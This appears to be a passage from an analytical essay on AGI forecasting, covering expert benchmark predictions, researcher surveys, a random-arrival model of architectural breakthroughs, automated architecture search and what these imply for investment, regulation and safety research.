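Forecasters have mostly been too cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU. On 8 May, before the survey had finished, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just short of the panel's prediction for METR's measure.

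The experts' LiveCodeBench miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. As a reader pointed out below the institute's article, the hard set had 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved two that no model had solved before. With 15 problems, a model whose true success rate is one in three will often score between 20 and 47 per cent, so the test was too small to show how badly the experts had done.

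Knowing about AI does not seem to have helped forecasters much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics, so this is only indirect evidence about AI forecasting. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that skilled forecasters earned their reputations by predicting current events months ahead, and that this skill may not carry over to strange events decades away.

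These errors are only weak evidence against the two-part worry, because people who hold it already expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and deny that the rise means much. Surprise on METR's measure is somewhat stronger evidence, since long software tasks are closer to work than exam questions are. The results do contradict the pessimists who said that scores themselves would flatten. Predictions about AGI in 2050 have no track record, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

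Individual forecasters have also changed direction. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, after rapid progress at Anthropic. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks a wider group, in which only one person moved a date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The writer, who also moved a date earlier in those months, adds that a good reasoner shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

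A forecast date that swings with each year's product launches probably reflects those launches more than any settled view of how far an architecture can go. Revising a forecast after news is sensible, but a strong new model from one company is only weak evidence about an architecture's limits.

### Breakthroughs that people expect soon

Among well-known researchers, Yann LeCun has been the firmest critic of scaling up language models, a view Digital Journal reported while he was still at Meta. Yet JEPA, the alternative he favours, can be built from Transformer layers. In late 2025, Ilya Sutskever complained about poor generalisation, but he treated it as a problem of learning and didn't blame attention. The scorecard describes the researcher Andrej Karpathy as an architecture sceptic who puts AGI about a decade away, which is late by Silicon Valley standards but early by those of the AAAI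 respondents. Written-out reasoning, Chollet's example of a recent breakthrough, needed no new architecture.

By contrast, Digital Journal quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the milestone could arrive as early as 2026. According to the scorecard, Elon Musk expects it by the end of that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it about a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Greg Brockman has the shortest timeline in this group, suggesting that people may date AGI to around GPT-6 Astra. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders have the advantage of seeing the next generation of models before anyone else, but are often unclear about what they mean by AGI. Digital Journal observes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing hardware.

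The two camps disagree less about architecture than about dates. LeCun and Sutskever deny that scale is sufficient, and few people at the leading companies now claim that it is, because they have added reinforcement learning, tools and new kinds of attention layer. The camps disagree about whether the remaining ideas are about as big as those or much bigger.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports a small survey from October 2026 in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Of these, 52.4 per cent said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. On timing, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, a total of 66 per cent. Since 66 and 52.4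 add up to more than 100, at least 18 per cent of the sample must believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will exist within five years.

With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and nobody knows how typical they are. Still, the overlap is a reason not to assume that "needs a breakthrough" means "decades away".

### How often new architectures arrive

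Instead of asking people, a forecaster can count past breakthroughs and assume that future ones arrive at random at the same average rate. If one arrives every m years on average, the chance of seeing none in t years is:

chance of none = e^(−t/m)

If major changes come at random, once every 10 years on average, the chance of none in the next 20 is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. If they come once every 20 years on average, it is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. It is hard to decide which changes count as major. For the 40 years from 1986 to 2026, a strict definition might include only the Transformer, the one design that took over nearly every subfield. A looser one would add trained convolutional networks and the LSTM. The loosest would also include attention in translation systems, large mixtures of experts and the return of recurrence in hybrids.

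| What counts as major | Events in 40 years | Average gap | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over nearly every subfield | 1 | 40 years | 61% |
| Led at least one large subfield | 3 | 13 years | 22% |
| Changed how leading models are built | 6 | 7 years | 5% |

The same history therefore gives a chance of a long stall anywhere from 5 to 61 per cent, depending entirely on the definition chosen. Worried people will tend to count strictly because they see hybrids as more of the same, while optimists will point to Gated DeltaNet as evidence of change.

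The small number of events adds further uncertainty. If three events occurred in 40 years, the usual 95 per cent range for random arrivals puts the true average gap between about 5 and 65 years. The chance of no event in 20 years then ranges from about 1 to 73 per cent. Averaging over the possible rates, with a standard assumption that favours none of them, gives (40/60)³, or about 30 per cent, rather than the 22 per cent in the table.

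The chance of a 20-year stall also depends on when the stall began. If it began in 2017, it needs only another 11 years without a major change. The chance of that is 33 per cent if major changes come once in 10 years on average, and 58 per cent if they come once in 20.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but the rate may have risen or fallen. Many more people now work on architecture, and 80 papers a month should find more than the handful of groups in the 1990s did. On the other hand, chips, software and researchers' habits have all adapted to the Transformer, and a rival has to outperform a much better-tuned architecture than the LSTM was.

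A new architecture also might not bring general intelligence. Suppose major changes arrive on average once in 10 years, and one in four removes whatever is holding current systems back. Then a change that removes the obstacle arrives on average once in 40 years, and the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 61 per cent, although about two new designs would probably have appeared in that time. The one-in-four figure is invented. The LSTM, the convolutional network and the Transformer did not produce general intelligence when they arrived, though the Transformer's supporters would say that it still will. Present methods could also produce general intelligence without a new architecture, in which case a stall in network design would matter little.

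### AI systems that search for architectures

If AI systems can do research on neural networks, the past rate of progress may not predict the future rate. OpenAI says that AI has already made meaningful design contributions to its latest models, but doesn't say how large they were. In outside tests by Kirgis and colleagues, however, agents could do the engineering but not the research. Among the Cybernews respondents, 26.2 per cent thought AI systems could already speed up their own development in a self-reinforcing way, while 35 per cent expected this to take between 3 and 25 years.

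Outsiders have little to check the companies' statements against. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI systems the most important early sign of rapid progress, and suggest that planners should revise long timelines if it passes 50 per cent. They say that only the companies are well placed to measure this share, that each has commercial reasons not to publish it, and that outside estimates would be far less reliable. A company that reports a high share may be right, but it has chosen the tasks, the definition of success and when to publish.

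*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, mostly from Meta, 2026) gives one example of how automated research on architecture works, using separate models to plan experiments and run them. The first model reads a record of past experiments and writes a work order with a goal, a method and a test of success. The second model, starting afresh each time, carries out the order and adds its results to the record. The first model then chooses the next experiment or stops.

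The system can also learn from its own research. Each environment has a "proxy" score between 0 and 1, which takes little compute and which the agent sees as it works, and a "gold" evaluation, which the agent sees only after it submits its final result. The reward for each decision is the increase in the best proxy score so far. If the score starts at 0.3 and the next three investigations bring it to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, with no penalty for the drop to 0.4. The system also learns to forecast how much improvement is still to come, so it can learn that a disappointing experiment is sometimes worth running.

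In 1995, Bourlard in effect asked speech researchers to accept a temporary drop in performance. An AI agent might be better at this than people because it has no career to protect, provided performance recovers before its research budget runs out. Neither the agent nor a doctoral student would be rewarded for a design that needs three years of tuning.

Training on the proxy improved the gold results in all four environments, including one for research on neural network designs that run on an ordinary processor. This is encouraging, but Samanta and colleagues warn that the two evaluations may rank results differently. In architecture research, the obvious proxy is a short training run on a small network, which favours changes that help early and at small scale. An agent that tries thousands of changes will find these, along with changes that only look good because of noise. The Evolved Transformer,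 also found by automated search, did poorly when Narang's team re-tested it.

The agents' findings are also modest. In two other experiments, on variants of the Transformer, the untrained system added gates that control how much each part of a layer writes to the residual stream, and combined an update that slowly forgets old information with attention that can subtract as well as add. People publish changes of this size every week. So far, the evidence is that agents can speed up refinement, which would do little to end a stall if the field already has too much refinement.

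Even a very capable agent would have to wait for training runs. Suppose finding the next major architecture would take people 20 years, half of it spent on thinking and programming and half on training networks at a scale large enough to be convincing. If AI does the first half ten times as fast, the search takes 11 years. Getting well below 10 years would require more compute or a way to judge designs from smaller tests. Agents might help develop such tests, and small tests that predict results at large scale would probably shorten a stall more than a larger number of proposals would.

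### Paying for the wrong guess

Someone who trusts scores too much may invest in the wrong thing. Russell told Live Science that AI companies had put in too much money to admit a mistake and drop out of the market for several years, so all they could do was invest more. Venture capitalists alone put $56 billion into generative AI in 2024. If the Transformer can't be improved much further, a successor could still use some of the computing capacity that money bought, because most of the likely successors run on the same chips. Money spent on practice examples aimed at particular benchmarks would be harder to recover. Thomas Dietterich, another contributor to the AAAI report, was calmer. He said big technologies have taken 10 to 20 years to show large returns and that the first companies often fail, though he expected a few to be wildly successful.

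Governments can make the same mistake by tying rules to a measure that stops working. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which is less time than many laws take to pass. Compute thresholds have a different weakness. Suppose a regulator imposes extra duties on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. A new architecture with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain would produce an equally capable model with 10^25, and the rule would not apply to it. A compute threshold alone is therefore less reliable the more likely it is that a better architecture will be found.

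Trusting scores too little also leaves people unprepared. Preparing for AGI is worthwhile whenever its probability, multiplied by the loss from being unprepared, exceeds the cost of preparing. If that loss would be 20 times the cost, any probability above 5 per cent is enough, and many people who answer "unlikely" would put the probability higher than that. A survey in which three-quarters of researchers think current approaches unlikely to reach AGI is therefore not enough reason for a minister to put off preparing. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They add that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave little time to prepare.

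How much to trust benchmark scores depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. An investor who wrongly believes the scores loses money, while an official who wrongly disbelieves them may expose a whole country to the consequences. Some decisions don't require a view on whether attention layers have a ceiling. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on the capabilities that models demonstrate, and help for workers on what happens in the labour market.

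Safety research is harder to arrange this way because it takes years and has to aim at some kind of system. Byrnes argues that a new paradigm could arrive suddenly and make much of the safety work on language models less useful. AlexNet only became possible once there were suitable chips and enough labelled pictures, but the data centres for the next design would already exist, so it could go from a small demonstration to an enormous training run within months. Methods that depend on how language models behave, such as reading the reasoning they write out, would not help with a system that doesn't reason in words. On this view, a long plateau in architecture is dangerous because it encourages people to specialise in a kind of system that could be replaced.

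The best argument for focusing safety work on today's systems is that they can already cause harm, and someone has to make them safe whatever comes next. Some of this work would also carry over to new architectures, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of a model's weights, and letting outsiders inspect a system before release. Recent changes in architecture have also come piece by piece, which gives safety researchers a chance to keep up. If major changes come at a rate of one every 10 years, there is a 61 per cent chance that none arrives in the next five, which is a good reason to spend most of the effort on language models. But the 39 per cent chance that one does arrive seems too large to ignore, and a funder could partly prepare for it fairly cheaply by supporting work that makes no assumption about the kind of network involved.
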